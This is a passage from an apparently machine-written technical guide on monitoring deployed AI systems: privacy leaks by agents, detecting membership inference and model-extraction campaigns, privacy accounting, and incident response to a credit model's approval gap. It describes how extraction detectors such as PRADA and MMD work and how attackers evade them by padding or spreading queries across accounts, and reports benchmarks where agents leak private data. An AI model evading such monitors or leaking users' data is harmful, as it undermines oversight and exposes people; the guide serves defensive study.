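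Most of the remaining leaks came from facts missing from the monitor's list, which included only 70.5% of the protected facts that the agent read. Wang and Zhang conclude that improving this list would help more than improving the monitor's decisions. Their monitor also lets messages through when it fails, which keeps the agent working but makes the monitor unsuitable as a defence against someone who can cause the failure. Deliberate attempts to extract data call for a monitor that also looks for suspicious patterns of requests.

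Other experiments have found a stronger conflict between privacy and usefulness. In *CI-Work* (2026), which simulates office work, agents violated privacy norms in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases, and agents that shared more of the necessary information also tended to leak more. An agent that says too little would score well on a monitor that reports only leaks, so the operator should also track completed tasks.

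Memory creates a similar problem, because a fact that one person shares for one purpose can reappear months later in another setting. *PiSAs* (2026) tested agents that work for several users. Without memory, their work was 58.9% complete, and information became visible to someone who shouldn't have access at a rate of 11.0%. Giving them both private and shared memory raised completeness to 65.5% and the exposure rate to 36.5%. With private memory alone, the exposure rate was 10.1%. A monitor that checks only outgoing emails would miss these violations, since the leak occurs when the agent writes to the shared store. The operator should treat each write to shared memory as a message to everyone who can read it.

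A check can also run when the agent retrieves a memory. *PersistBench* (2026) proposes a "contextual firewall" that would test whether a stored fact is relevant to the current request and ask the user when that is unclear. This is still an idea for future work, and its leak rate has not been measured.

Retraining can make an agent more likely to leak personal data, even when the new data contains no secrets. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that a model trained further to be more helpful could start including details from memory where they didn't belong, such as a family inheritance dispute in a visa application. Canaries would not reveal this change, because the details come from the user's stored profile, not the training data. After each retraining, the operator should run the same set of agent tasks several times each, alongside the canary test.

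## Detecting extraction attempts and cumulative privacy loss

A chatbot's replies can each pass every check described so far and still reveal something about a person when taken together. One way this can happen is through membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a clinic trained a model only on patients with HIV, anyone who learns that Maria Keller's record was included also learns her diagnosis. Models tend to respond slightly differently to records they were trained on, and many of these differences can add up to strong evidence that a record was included.

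Training-data extraction means getting a model to reproduce records it memorised. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) treats extraction and membership inference, which tests whether a record was in the training data, as part of a continuum, because a model that memorises a record may both reveal its presence and regenerate it. Developers often train models to resist extraction, but *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) notes that memorised text survives this later training.

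### Scoring each account's queries

To find such attempts, a monitor has to group queries by account and look for patterns. Each pattern can also have an innocent cause:

| Signal | What the monitor calculates | An innocent cause at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Queries per day, compared with similar accounts | A broker has many clients |
| Repetition | Share of queries that reuse one template with a new name or number | An employee is working through a list |
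| Similarity | How close a query is to earlier queries or to one stored document | A customer rewords a question about their own loan |
| Departure from normal use | Difference between the account's topics and those of past users | The lender has launched a new product |

Software measures similarity by turning each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) uses embeddings to protect the documents a chatbot searches for answers. A query designed to test whether a document is in the collection usually resembles that document far more than any other, so the detector flags queries whose best match is unusually close. It remained reliable against an attack disguised as ordinary questions. But a customer's question about their own loan would also match one file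 closely, so the lender would need to check whether the file belongs to that customer.

Most published detectors are designed to catch model extraction, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The results are a useful guide to detecting the extraction of personal data, because both attacks require many related queries. A monitor that looks only for intrusions would miss extraction that doesn't involve a break-in. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes operators who extracted the company's models' hidden reasoning without compromising a database.

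### PRADA's test on distances

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, introduced an influential early detector for image classifiers. It works like this:

1. For each new image, find the closest earlier image from the same client that the model put in the same class, and record the distance between them.
2. After 100 queries, discard distances more than three standard deviations from the average.
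3. Use the Shapiro–Wilk test to measure how closely the remaining distances follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.
4. Raise an alarm if the result, W, falls below a threshold.

The test calculates:

W = (Σ aᵢx₍ᵢ₎)² ÷ Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, x̄ is the average distance, and aᵢ are fixed weights based on the values expected from a normal distribution. W is close to 1 when the distances are approximately normally distributed.

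Distances between random points in a bounded space roughly fit a normal distribution, and Juuti and colleagues expected distances between ordinary queries to do the same. Attackers at the time often made artificial images by changing earlier ones in fixed steps, which produced many nearly identical distances.

On handwritten digits, a threshold of 0.96 caught all three attacks tested, two of them within 130 queries, with no false alarms. On road signs, a threshold of 0.87 gave no false alarms but missed one of four attacks. Raising it to 0.94 caught all four but caused many false alarms when a simulated car sent successive pictures of the same sign as it approached. Juuti and colleagues acknowledged that PRADA might not be reliable everywhere. They also estimated that an attacker who knew the test could evade it by adding three to ten times as many dummy queries.

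*D-ADD* (2025) points out that PRADA's assumption suits attacks that mix real and artificial inputs. An attacker who sends only natural text would not be expected to produce the distances PRADA uses to detect attacks.

### Recent results on text

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) tested PRADA on text queries. It flagged 51.6% of ordinary users and 49.0% of attackers, so an alarm was essentially no help in identifying attackers.

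Their own detector compares a window of 1,500 queries with past normal traffic, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = S(new, new) + S(past, past) − 2 × S(new, past)

S is the average similarity between pairs of queries from the two batches. If both batches contain the same mix of queries, the result is close to zero. The detector sets its alarm level by comparing batches of normal queries with each other, so it needs no examples of attacks.

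The method raised false alarms in 0.3% of normal query windows. It detected 59% of windows in which 5% of queries were hostile, 94% when the share was 10%, and all of them when it was 25% or more. In a smaller set of tests with a 5% hostile share, detection fell from 74% with windows of 1,500 queries to 1% with windows of 100. Someone checking for a single person's record might never send enough queries for this method to work.

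The baseline also has to be free of hostile queries. When 5% of the baseline queries were hostile, the detector flagged 63% of normal windows but almost none of the windows in which 5% of queries were attacks. If an attacker starts before monitoring begins, the detector could therefore treat the attack queries as normal.

The low false alarm rate may not hold in practice either. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested the MMD method on real chatbot conversations from successive weeks. With the alarm level set for 1% false alarms, the actual rate was 11.6%. Liu and colleagues had drawn their baseline and test queries from the same pool, so their test did not capture changes in users' interests over time.

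### Activity spread over many accounts

An attacker can also spread queries across many accounts and providers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges with the company's models to three Chinese AI companies, which it says used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is roughly 700 exchanges per account, few enough for many of the accounts to look like those of legitimate heavy users. In a joint advisory on such campaigns, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) add that the companies deliberately spread their activity across providers, which may leave no single provider able to see the whole pattern.

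Khilar simulated extraction campaigns by placing 50 cooperating accounts among real users. Monitors that scored each account separately caught almost none of the campaigns. A monitor that looked for groups of accounts with unusually similar topics caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms.

But the 50 accounts made up between 14% and 50% of all accounts in each test. They would be 0.05% of 100,000 users, and Khilar found no usable detector at shares of 2.5% or below. Harmless groups that tested the model from three or ten accounts also set off the monitor in about 80% of weeks. The paired-prompt bias tests described earlier could look just as suspicious, since they repeat the same request many times, changing only the name. An operator can register its own testers in advance, but an outside auditor may not want to announce a test.

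Better software can't remove this problem entirely. Suppose a harmless group appears in a share π of weeks and its queries follow exactly the same pattern as an attack. Khilar proves that a monitor with a false alarm rate of at most α can then detect at most α/π of attacks. If the group appears in one week out of five and the operator accepts a 1% false alarm rate, the monitor will catch at most 5% of attacks.

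Payment records and network addresses can provide evidence that the queries don't. Anthropic traced one campaign through request metadata and infrastructure while it was still running. Given 30% of the cooperating accounts, Khilar's monitor used their queries to find nearly all the others, although this test also assumed the operator knew the size of the campaign.

Defences against bulk copying appear to be improving. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the amount of data copiers collect by around 90% to 99%. In Khilar's experiments, campaigns that evaded every detector transferred at most 42% as much ability as an easily detected one. These results are less reassuring for privacy, because someone looking for Maria Keller's diagnosis needs only one useful answer, not the thousands a copier needs.

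### Adding up privacy loss

An operator that can't reliably recognise attackers can instead limit what anyone could learn from its answers. Differential privacy sets such a limit by adding noise, and privacy accounting tracks the limit over many releases. The full definition has a second parameter, delta (δ):

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Epsilon limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. Delta allows a small probability that this limit fails. Delta should be much smaller than one divided by the number of people in the data. With 10,000 people, a program that published the full record of one randomly chosen person would satisfy the definition of differential privacy with a delta of 0.0001.

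*From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026) explains that these parameters directly limit membership inference. When delta is negligible, a test that wrongly flags 1% of people outside the data can correctly flag at most about 1.1% of those inside if epsilon is 0.1, or 2.7% if epsilon is 1.

Suppose the lender publishes a weekly figure on missed payments among the same group of borrowers, with an epsilon of 0.1 each time. Under the simple composition rule, the epsilons add up, so 100 releases have a total epsilon of 10. If each report covered different people, as weekly approval counts mostly do, the total for someone who applied once would be only 0.1.

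The advanced composition rule gives a lower total in exchange for an added delta, δ′. For k releases:

total ε = kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k × ln(1/δ′))

With 100 releases and an added delta of 0.00001, this is 1.05 + 4.80, or about 5.9. The total is lower because some noisy results make a person's presence in the data seem more likely and others make it seem less likely, so the losses partly cancel. For fewer than 29 releases at these settings, the simple rule gives the lower figure.

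Even an epsilon of 5.9 is a weak guarantee. It allows a membership test that wrongly flags 1% of people outside the data to identify more than 99% of the people in it. Most real attacks would be much less accurate, but the guarantee alone doesn't rule out such a test.

### Privacy filters and odometers

The advanced rule lets an analyst choose each question after seeing earlier answers, but the number of releases and their epsilons must be fixed in advance. A lender that sees a worrying figure, however, will want extra reports. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, proved that the simple rule remains valid when the analyst chooses the number of releases and their epsilons along the way. The advanced rule doesn't, because an analyst could stop just when the loss happened to be unusually high, a problem similar to the one that invalidates repeated significance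 tests.

A privacy filter stops releases before the total privacy loss exceeds a preset budget, while a privacy odometer has no preset budget and reports an upper bound on the loss so far.

Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, improved both. For releases with no delta of their own, their filter refuses any release that would take the following figure above the budget:

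√(2 × ln(1/δ) × Σεᵢ²) + ½ × Σεᵢ²

Although each εᵢ can depend on all earlier results, the whole series provably satisfies differential privacy, with the budget as its epsilon and the chosen δ as its delta. With a budget of 5.3 and a delta of 0.00001, the lender could make 100 releases at 0.1 each, while a filter using the simple rule would stop after 53. Because the formula depends on the sum of squares, a single, more precise report at 0.2 uses as much of the budget as four reports at 0.1.

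An odometer has a harder job because its reading must be valid at every moment. Its guarantee is:

P(the loss ever exceeds the reading) ≤ δ

Rogers and colleagues proved that no odometer can match the advanced rule at every moment, so its reading has to be somewhat higher. Whitehouse and colleagues kept the difference small using Ville's inequality, which also limits false alarms in the betting test. The table applies their formulas to the lender's releases, with a delta of 0.00001 and an odometer tuned in advance for about 100 releases.

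| Releases at ε = 0.1 | Simple sum | Budget the filter needs | Odometer reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 200 | 20.0 | 7.8 | 8.4 |

A filter suits automated reports because it enforces the limit without supervision. An odometer is more useful when analysts don't yet know how many questions they will need, but someone has to decide when to stop.

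Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* that a filter based on the full probability distribution of the loss can exceed its budget when the analyst chooses releases adaptively. Tracking the full distribution can save more of the budget than tracking a single epsilon, and the excess is limited, but the lender shouldn't assume that a more exact calculation gives a valid filter.

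### Why most chatbots have no such guarantee

A differential privacy guarantee holds against any attack strategy, including ones nobody has invented yet. It also holds however many accounts an attacker opens, as long as every release counts against one shared budget. If the lender gave each account its own budget, 1,000 cooperating accounts could use up 1,000 budgets. An anomaly detector has no comparable guarantee, because its measured detection rate applies only to attacks like those in the test.

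Developers can't add privacy accounting to most deployed language models, because they trained those models without the noise that differential privacy requires. Such a model has no useful epsilon, the bound on privacy loss that accounting adds up, so counting its answers doesn't measure cumulative loss. Training with noise also makes a model less capable, and it requires developers to decide what counts as one person's data when details about that person appear in many documents.

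*VaultGemma* (2025) presents what was then the largest open-weight language model trained from the start with differential privacy. Because this method adds noise during training, people can ask the model any number of questions without increasing the privacy loss for the training data. The guarantee doesn't cover what users type in later or documents the model retrieves. Tests detected no memorisation, but the model was less useful than models trained without this protection.

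Researchers have also built chatbots that add noise when they use private documents, but many report an epsilon for only one answer. If each answer costs 5, the simple rule gives a total of 500 after 100 answers. Zhang calculates that even the best general composition rule saves almost nothing when each answer costs that much. Two other designs limit the total:

- *Private-RAG* (2025) uses a separate filter for each document and stops using a document when its budget runs out. The loss for each document stays limited however many questions people ask, but the most useful documents disappear first.
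- Another design creates an artificial set of documents once, with noise, and answers every question from that. One such system has an epsilon of 10 and a delta of 0.001. Further questions cost nothing, but any detail missing from the artificial documents is unavailable.

Both protect individual documents, which isn't always enough to protect a person who appears in several. Zhang notes that if a patient has 20 records, an epsilon of 10 per document guarantees only an epsilon of 200 for the patient. Showing users the original source documents would also break the guarantee, however much noise the answers contain.

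Differential privacy is also unsuitable when the answer has to depend on one person's data. A borrower who asks the lender's chatbot for their balance needs the exact figure. To protect that figure, the lender has to verify who is asking and give the chatbot access only to that person's file.

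## From alarm to decision

When a monitor raises an alarm, someone has to find out what happened and decide what to do about it. The lender's CUSUM raised its alarm in week 6 and pointed to a change around week 2, but it can't show the cause. Staff follow seven steps:

1. Preserve the evidence.
2. Rule out a data fault.
3. Confirm the gap on fresh data.
4. Estimate who was affected.
5. Find the cause.
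6. Choose a response.
7. Record the findings and the decision.

### Preserving the evidence and checking the data

Before anyone repairs anything, the lender copies the decision log, the inputs as the model received them, each model version in use since launch, and the monitor's code and settings. It also pauses the routine deletion of group data for those weeks, because nobody could recalculate the gap without that data. The copy is sensitive, so the lender limits who can open it and sets a date for deleting it. A customer of an outside supplier can't copy the model, so it has to rely on saved replies and version labels.

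The monitor's own data may have caused the alarm. Suppose a branch uploads its decisions late, and 30 of group B's usual 120 approvals miss the weekly cut-off. The monitor counts 90 approvals out of 170 decisions, or 53%, and reports a gap of 0.07 even though the model's actual approval rates have not changed. Comparing the log's totals with those in the loan system would reveal the missing entries. New census tables could also move the gap by changing which group each applicant is estimated to belong to.

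A fault in the model's inputs is more serious, because the model may already have refused people using bad data. Davis and colleagues note that correcting technical errors, such as those that follow a change in data standards, can sometimes restore a model's performance. The lender would still have to reconsider the applicants it refused while the fault lasted. Suppose, though, that staff find neither kind of fault.

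### Confirming the gap and counting the people affected

Measurements from the weeks that set off an alarm tend to overstate the gap, because a CUSUM is most likely to reach its alarm level when chance has pushed the measured gap up. The lender therefore measures the gap again in the four weeks after the alarm. It finds a gap of 0.10 with a 95% margin of about 0.04, so the whole range lies above the tolerance.

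This second test lets the lender keep a sensitive first alarm. If the true gap is exactly 0.05, the CUSUM raises a false alarm about every 29 weeks. Only 2.5% of these alarms would pass the second test, so a confirmed false alarm would come about once in 22 years.

However, group B loses about 80 approvals during the four-week wait. The second test confirms a true gap of 0.10 only about 72% of the time, so an inconclusive result is a reason to keep the alarm open. The lender should set the length of the test in advance, or staff could keep adding weeks until they get the answer they want.

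By the end of week 10, the gap has lasted about nine weeks. The lender has refused about 900 of group B's 1,800 applicants. At group A's approval rate, it would have refused 720, so the gap represents about 180 lost approvals. We can't tell from the gap which of the 900 people would have been approved.

### Whether the applicant mix explains the gap

At launch, half of each group's applicants wanted car loans and half wanted home improvement loans. Group A's figures haven't changed, but group B's have:

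| Group B | Share of applicants at launch | Share now | Approved at launch | Approved now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car loans | 50% | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Home improvement loans | 50% | 60% | 40% | 30% |

If the mix alone had changed, the lender would now approve 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 40%, or 56%, of group B. The mix therefore accounts for 0.04 of the gap. The other 0.06 comes from the fall in home improvement approvals.

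This split depends on which group's mix of loans the lender uses. If group B had its current approval rates but group A's mix, its overall rate would be 55%. The unexplained gap would then be 0.05, just within the tolerance, instead of 0.06. The lender should choose its method before it sees the result. Group B's own mix makes more sense because it counts the people who actually applied.

Explaining a gap doesn't make it acceptable, so the lender has to ask whether repayment records justify its stricter standard for home improvement loans, and whether a different standard would work as well with a smaller gap. It should also check whether its own brokers or advertising steered group B towards these loans.

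The lender must also limit what it adjusts for. If the model doesn't use group membership, two applicants with identical inputs get the same decision, so adjusting for every input would remove any gap between groups, including one caused by an unfair input. Adjusting for loan type is reasonable if applicants chose it freely, but adjusting for a credit score that reflects past discrimination is much harder to defend.

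Hospitals also have to work out whether a change in the figures comes from the model or from something else. Davis and colleagues followed a model at Vanderbilt that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. In the last year of data, the ratio of actual to predicted returns may have begun to fall. That could mean care had improved or the model had become less accurate, and the ratio alone couldn't show which.

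### Finding the cause

Suppose the lender updated its model at the start of week 2, so the update is an obvious possible cause. Staff run the four new weeks of applications through the saved launch version. It approves 35% of group B's home improvement applicants, while the current version approves 30%. Both approve 40% of group A's.

The update therefore accounts for half of the fall from 40% to 30%, and other changes in the applicants, such as lower incomes, account for the rest. Of the total gap of 0.10, 0.04 comes from the mix of loans, 0.03 from other changes in the applicants and 0.03 from the update.

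This comparison also identifies the applicants affected. If the update only turned approvals into refusals, it led to about six more refusals a week in group B, or 54 over nine weeks. The lender can contact each of these applicants and reconsider the application.

To find out which part of the update is responsible, staff can test its inputs. *KAISEN* evaluated an automatic version of this on its synthetic patients, using two measurements:

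- **Sensitivity to proxies.** Proxies are inputs that can stand in for group membership. The software replaced the disadvantaged group's values for them with those of a reference group and measured how far the predictions moved. A large movement suggests that the model relies on them.
- **Disagreement with the records.** The software compared how far predictions differed from recorded outcomes inside and outside the group. A large excess inside the group suggests errors in its records.

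The software compared both figures with those from a matched population that had no built-in disparity, then gave one diagnosis. It was right in all 144 controlled cases, where there was at most one built-in cause and the software had the right proxies.

*KAISEN* then gave the software unrelated inputs in place of the real proxies. The software identified none of the 48 disparities caused by the model. It reported no material disparity in 36 cases and attributed the disparity to the records in the other 12, which would have led investigators to examine the records instead of the model. Its output gave no sign that the test had failed. In another 48 cases, both the model and the records contributed to the disparity, but the software could give only one answer. It chose the model in 21 cases and the records in 27.

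The lender's alarm has several causes too, so a tool that reports only one would mislead the lender. The lender also has no matched population without a disparity for comparison. The closest substitute is its launch period, which may have had hidden problems.

*KAISEN* recommends choosing and justifying the proxies before the test and reporting them with the result. The lender might list postal area, type of employment and time at the current address. A negative result would then mean only that the test found no problem with those three inputs. The reasons the lender gives refused applicants can also suggest proxies to test. For example, if "short time at current address" became much more common in group B's refusals after week 2, staff would have good reason to examine that input.

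### Choosing and recording a response

The lender can set out its possible responses before any alarm occurs, from the mildest to the most drastic:

| Response | What happens at the lender | Who decides | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Staff record the alarm and keep watching | The analyst on duty | An alarm, even if a data fault might explain it |
| Human review | Loan officers recheck the model's refusals | Head of lending | An alarm with no data fault |
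| Restriction | The model stops deciding one type of loan | Head of lending and compliance officer | Fresh data that confirm a gap in that type |
| Rollback | The lender returns to the earlier version | Compliance officer and the model's technical owner | A comparison showing that the update contributed and that the earlier version is safe to use |
| Suspension | People or a tested backup make all decisions | A senior executive named in advance | Serious harm that narrower measures can't stop |

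As soon as the lender had ruled out a data fault, it would start human review while it waited for fresh data. Reviewing only group B's refusals would mean treating applicants differently because of their group, which could itself be unlawful. Officers should therefore review every home improvement refusal, about 324 a week. At 15 minutes each, that would occupy two full-time staff.

After the comparison, the lender could roll back the update, but that would reduce the gap only to 0.07, still above the tolerance. Loan type would explain all but 0.03 of that gap, so whether the rollback is enough depends on whether the lender can defend its standard for home improvement loans.

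An operator sometimes has few options. Davis and colleagues report that drift has forced operators to deactivate proprietary clinical tools, whose licences may forbid local repairs. They also stress that staff need to know when a tool is paused. Staff should in turn report problems to the operator, because they may notice a failure before the monitor detects it.

*Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems*, a training text from Fundamentals of Secure AI Systems with Personal Data, recommends a response team that includes data scientists, engineers, lawyers and communications staff, with written instructions for likely incidents. The team also needs the power to act. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced in Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,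 training and authority.

The final record should contain the alarm, the checks, the size of each suspected cause, the people affected, the decision and the name of whoever made it. It should also give the reason staff closed any alarm without action, and a date for checking whether the response worked.

### Why a leak calls for immediate containment

The lender can reasonably spend four weeks confirming a gap, because it can reopen an application later. A leak needs a faster response, because one reply can prove it and nobody can undo the disclosure of a diagnosis to a stranger. Containing a leak can also cause little disruption, since blocking a reply or switching off a shared memory store leaves the rest of the service running.

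In March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a software bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. While investigating further, the company found that the same bug might have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period. If it had waited to understand the whole problem before taking ChatGPT offline, more people's data could have been exposed.

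After a leak, the lender would block the output, disable the function that produced it and ask the recipient to delete the data. It would keep an encrypted copy as evidence, then search its logs for other people affected.

The response still has to match the strength of the evidence. When fewer than one scanner alarm in a hundred is real, as in the earlier example, masking each flagged reply makes sense but shutting down the chatbot each time doesn't. Some bias failures also need an immediate response. If the lender normally approves 24 of group B's 40 applicants a day and suddenly approves two, it shouldn't wait four weeks to confirm that something is wrong.

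### Alarm fatigue

People who receive too many alarms begin to ignore them. Most measurements of this come from hospitals. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew et al., 2014) reports more than 2.5 million alarms from patient monitors in five intensive care units over 31 days. Of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms the researchers checked, 89% were false.

Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied how 112 primary care clinicians responded to automatic reminders. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during the same visit, and it also fell as the share of repeated reminders grew. This suggests that repeating an alarm is a poor way to get attention, though the decline may have had other causes. Ignoring an alert also isn't always a mistake, since many alerts are irrelevant.

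A bias monitor produces far fewer alarms than a heart monitor, but most can still be false. At the lender's usual alarm level, a branch with 20 group B applicants a week would have a false alarm about every ten weeks, so ten such branches would together have about one a week. If those ten branches had one real violation a year, about one alarm in 53 would be real.

The lender can reduce the burden by setting the alarm level separately for each branch and confirming alarms on fresh data before escalating them. It can also combine alarms with a common cause, since one broken data feed may set off all ten. Tracking the share of alarms that lead to action would show whether the monitor is wasting people's time.

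### Arguments for and against automatic shutdown

Software can suspend a model when no one is available to read an alarm, or when a manager who would lose revenue wants to keep it running. An organisation that commits to a shutdown rule in advance can't easily talk itself out of acting once a violation occurs.

But shutting down a model can do more harm than leaving it on. If a sepsis warning system misses more cases in one group, switching it off removes the warnings for everyone, including the patients in that group whom it still helps. If the lender switched off its model, people would have to decide 1,000 applications a week. At half an hour each, that would take more than 12 full-time staff, and their decisions might be no fairer than the model's.

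An automatic rule can also shut down a model in response to the wrong change. When Vanderbilt's suicide-risk model was used more widely, the number of patients screened per true case rose, but the model still worked about as well as before for its original patients. An automatic shutdown based on that number would have switched it off for them too. An outsider could also deliberately trigger a shutdown by sending fake applications or making a chatbot produce text that resembles card numbers.

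Davis and colleagues list as an open question whether and when a change in fairness should lead to a pause. Automatic action is easiest to justify when it is narrow and reversible. For example, software can safely block one reply or send applications for one type of loan to human officers. Automatically suspending a whole model requires a test with a very low false alarm rate, such as the betting test, and a backup that staff have already tried.

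### Reporting deadlines in the EU

Investigators may have to notify an authority before they finish. The main EU deadlines are:

| Event | Who must act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | The organisation responsible for the data tells the data protection authority | Without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Personal data breach likely to cause a high risk to people | The same organisation tells the people affected | Without undue delay |
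| Serious incident with a high-risk AI system | The system's provider tells the market surveillance authority | At most 15 days after becoming aware |
| Serious incident involving a death | The same | At most 10 days |
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The same | At most 2 days |

The data breach rules are in Articles 33 and 34 of the GDPR. An organisation can send information in stages, but it must explain the delay if it misses the 72-hour deadline. It must also document the breaches it doesn't report. A supplier that handles data for the lender must tell the lender about a breach without undue delay.

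According to guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, an organisation becomes aware of a breach when it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. An unchecked scanner alarm may not meet this test, but the organisation must investigate it promptly. The reporting period includes weekends, so someone has to be available then to review likely leaks. A gap in approval rates on its own isn't a personal data breach.

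These rules may change. In October 2026 the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced a negotiating position on simplifying data protection and incident reporting. DiarioSabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports that the position would extend deadlines and revisit which breaches organisations must report, but that no obligation has changed yet.

Article 73 of the AI Act sets the incident deadlines. A "serious incident" includes an infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights, according to the amended text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Unlawful discrimination by a credit model could therefore qualify as one.

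The 15 days are an outer limit. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires the provider to report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or that a causal link is reasonably likely. The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before it informs the authorities, it must not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A lender that built its own model should therefore keep an unaltered copy of the faulty version when it rolls back.

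Article 72 requires providers to monitor high-risk systems throughout their lifetime by collecting and analysing performance data, including data from the organisations that use the system (Springlex, *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan*). Financial institutions can build this monitoring into their existing governance systems, according to the text on DATUREX. The amending law on EUR-Lex requires the Commission to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

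Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must tell the provider immediately about a serious incident. If they have reason to think that normal use endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend the system and inform the authority.

The amending law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It didn't change the date of Article 73, which requires serious incidents to be reported, and some copies of the Act still give that date as August 2026. But the reporting duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them don't apply yet. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* therefore gives the later dates for incident reporting. The central bank still lists the Commission's guidance on serious incidents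 as a draft.

Systems already in use before those dates are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly. A lender could therefore run an old credit model for years without these duties, although they might apply after a major update. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

### US duties that concern bias

US lenders have no general duty to report an approval gap to a regulator within a fixed number of days. Regulation B does require them to notify applicants of a decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. When they refuse credit, they must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. This duty applies even if the lender doesn't understand how its model makes decisions.

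Some state and local rules on employment go further:

- New York City requires an independent bias audit within the past year before an employer uses an automated hiring tool, and the employer must publish a summary.
- Illinois has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and requires them to tell workers when they use it for employment decisions.
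- California has required employers since October 2025 to keep data from automated decision systems for at least four years.

A lender that confirms an approval gap and does nothing may be creating evidence against itself, because its own records could be used in a lawsuit. Regulation B protects the results of some voluntary self-tests, but only if the lender corrects any likely violation it finds. Paired tests with invented applicants might qualify. The weekly approval gap probably wouldn't, because the protection excludes information the lender could derive from its existing loan files.

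## Correcting the model

Rolling back the lender's update would leave a gap of 0.07, so the lender may also have to change its decisions or its model. The table lists five ways to do this, fastest first.

| Remedy | Takes effect | Data needed | Does a person's group affect the decision directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override individual decisions | At the next application | Each applicant's group | Yes |
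| Set a separate cutoff for each group | Within days | Scores and groups, plus outcomes if the aim is equal error rates | Yes |
| Recalibrate the scores | Within days of receiving outcomes | Scores and outcomes | Only if each group has its own correction |
| Retrain | Within weeks | New or reweighted training data | Usually not |
| Predict a different outcome | Within months | Records of the new outcome | No |

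The last column largely determines the legal risk. Regulation B forbids US lenders from considering race or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction unless the law permits or requires it. Since 1991, federal employment law has also forbidden employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs by race or sex. The 2026 change to credit rules ended disparate-impact claims but kept the ban on disparate treatment. A lender may therefore face more risk under federal credit law for giving group B a lower cutoff than for leaving the gap uncorrected, although state law may still require it to act. In the EU, a separate cutoff by ethnic origin would normally be direct discrimination, with narrow exceptions for positive action.

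### Overriding decisions as they are made

A fairness shield receives each recommendation from the model and makes the final decision. Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Shields*, designed one that works like this:

1. The operator chooses the largest permitted gap and a period, such as 100 decisions, after which the gap must be within that limit.
2. For each applicant, the shield receives the person's group, the model's recommendation and a cost for overriding it.
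3. The shield calculates the expected cost of each choice, given the approvals so far and the applicants likely to follow. Any sequence that ends with too large a gap has an infinite cost.
4. It takes the cheaper choice.

In tests on public datasets, unshielded models broke the limit on demographic parity in 44% of cases and the limit on equal opportunity in 65%, while shielded models never broke either. The guarantee holds even if the shield's forecast of future applicants is wrong, though the shield may then override more decisions than necessary. The loss of accuracy was small in most cases but grew as the limits became stricter.

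Meeting the limit in every period doesn't guarantee meeting it overall. Suppose 90 applicants come from group A and 10 from group B in one period, and a lender approves 80% of each group. In the next period, 10 come from A and 90 from B, and the lender approves 20% of each. The gap in approval rates is zero in both periods, but overall the lender has approved 74% of A and 26% of B. A version of the shield that accounts for past periods avoided this problem in all the demographic parity tests.

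To bring the lender's gap from 0.10 down to 0.05, a shield could approve ten more group B applicants a week or refuse 40 more from group A. If every override carries the same penalty, the shield will approve the ten. But it has no information about their finances, so it could approve a very risky applicant after the model has refused a sounder one. A larger penalty for overriding clear-cut cases would direct the shield to borderline applicants. Cano and colleagues describe this option but did not test it.

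A shield also reacts to random variation. Even if the lender's model treated both groups alike, the weekly gap would pass 0.05 in one direction or the other about one week in five, and the shield would correct it by overriding decisions. A shield for equal opportunity also requires the true outcome after each decision, which the lender won't know for a year.

Energy shields, a newer type, override decisions at random, with a probability that rises as the gap grows. *Energy Shields for Fairness* compares them with two of the earlier shields over 500 decisions:

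| Shield | Average final gap | Overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Energy shield | 0.026 | 25 |
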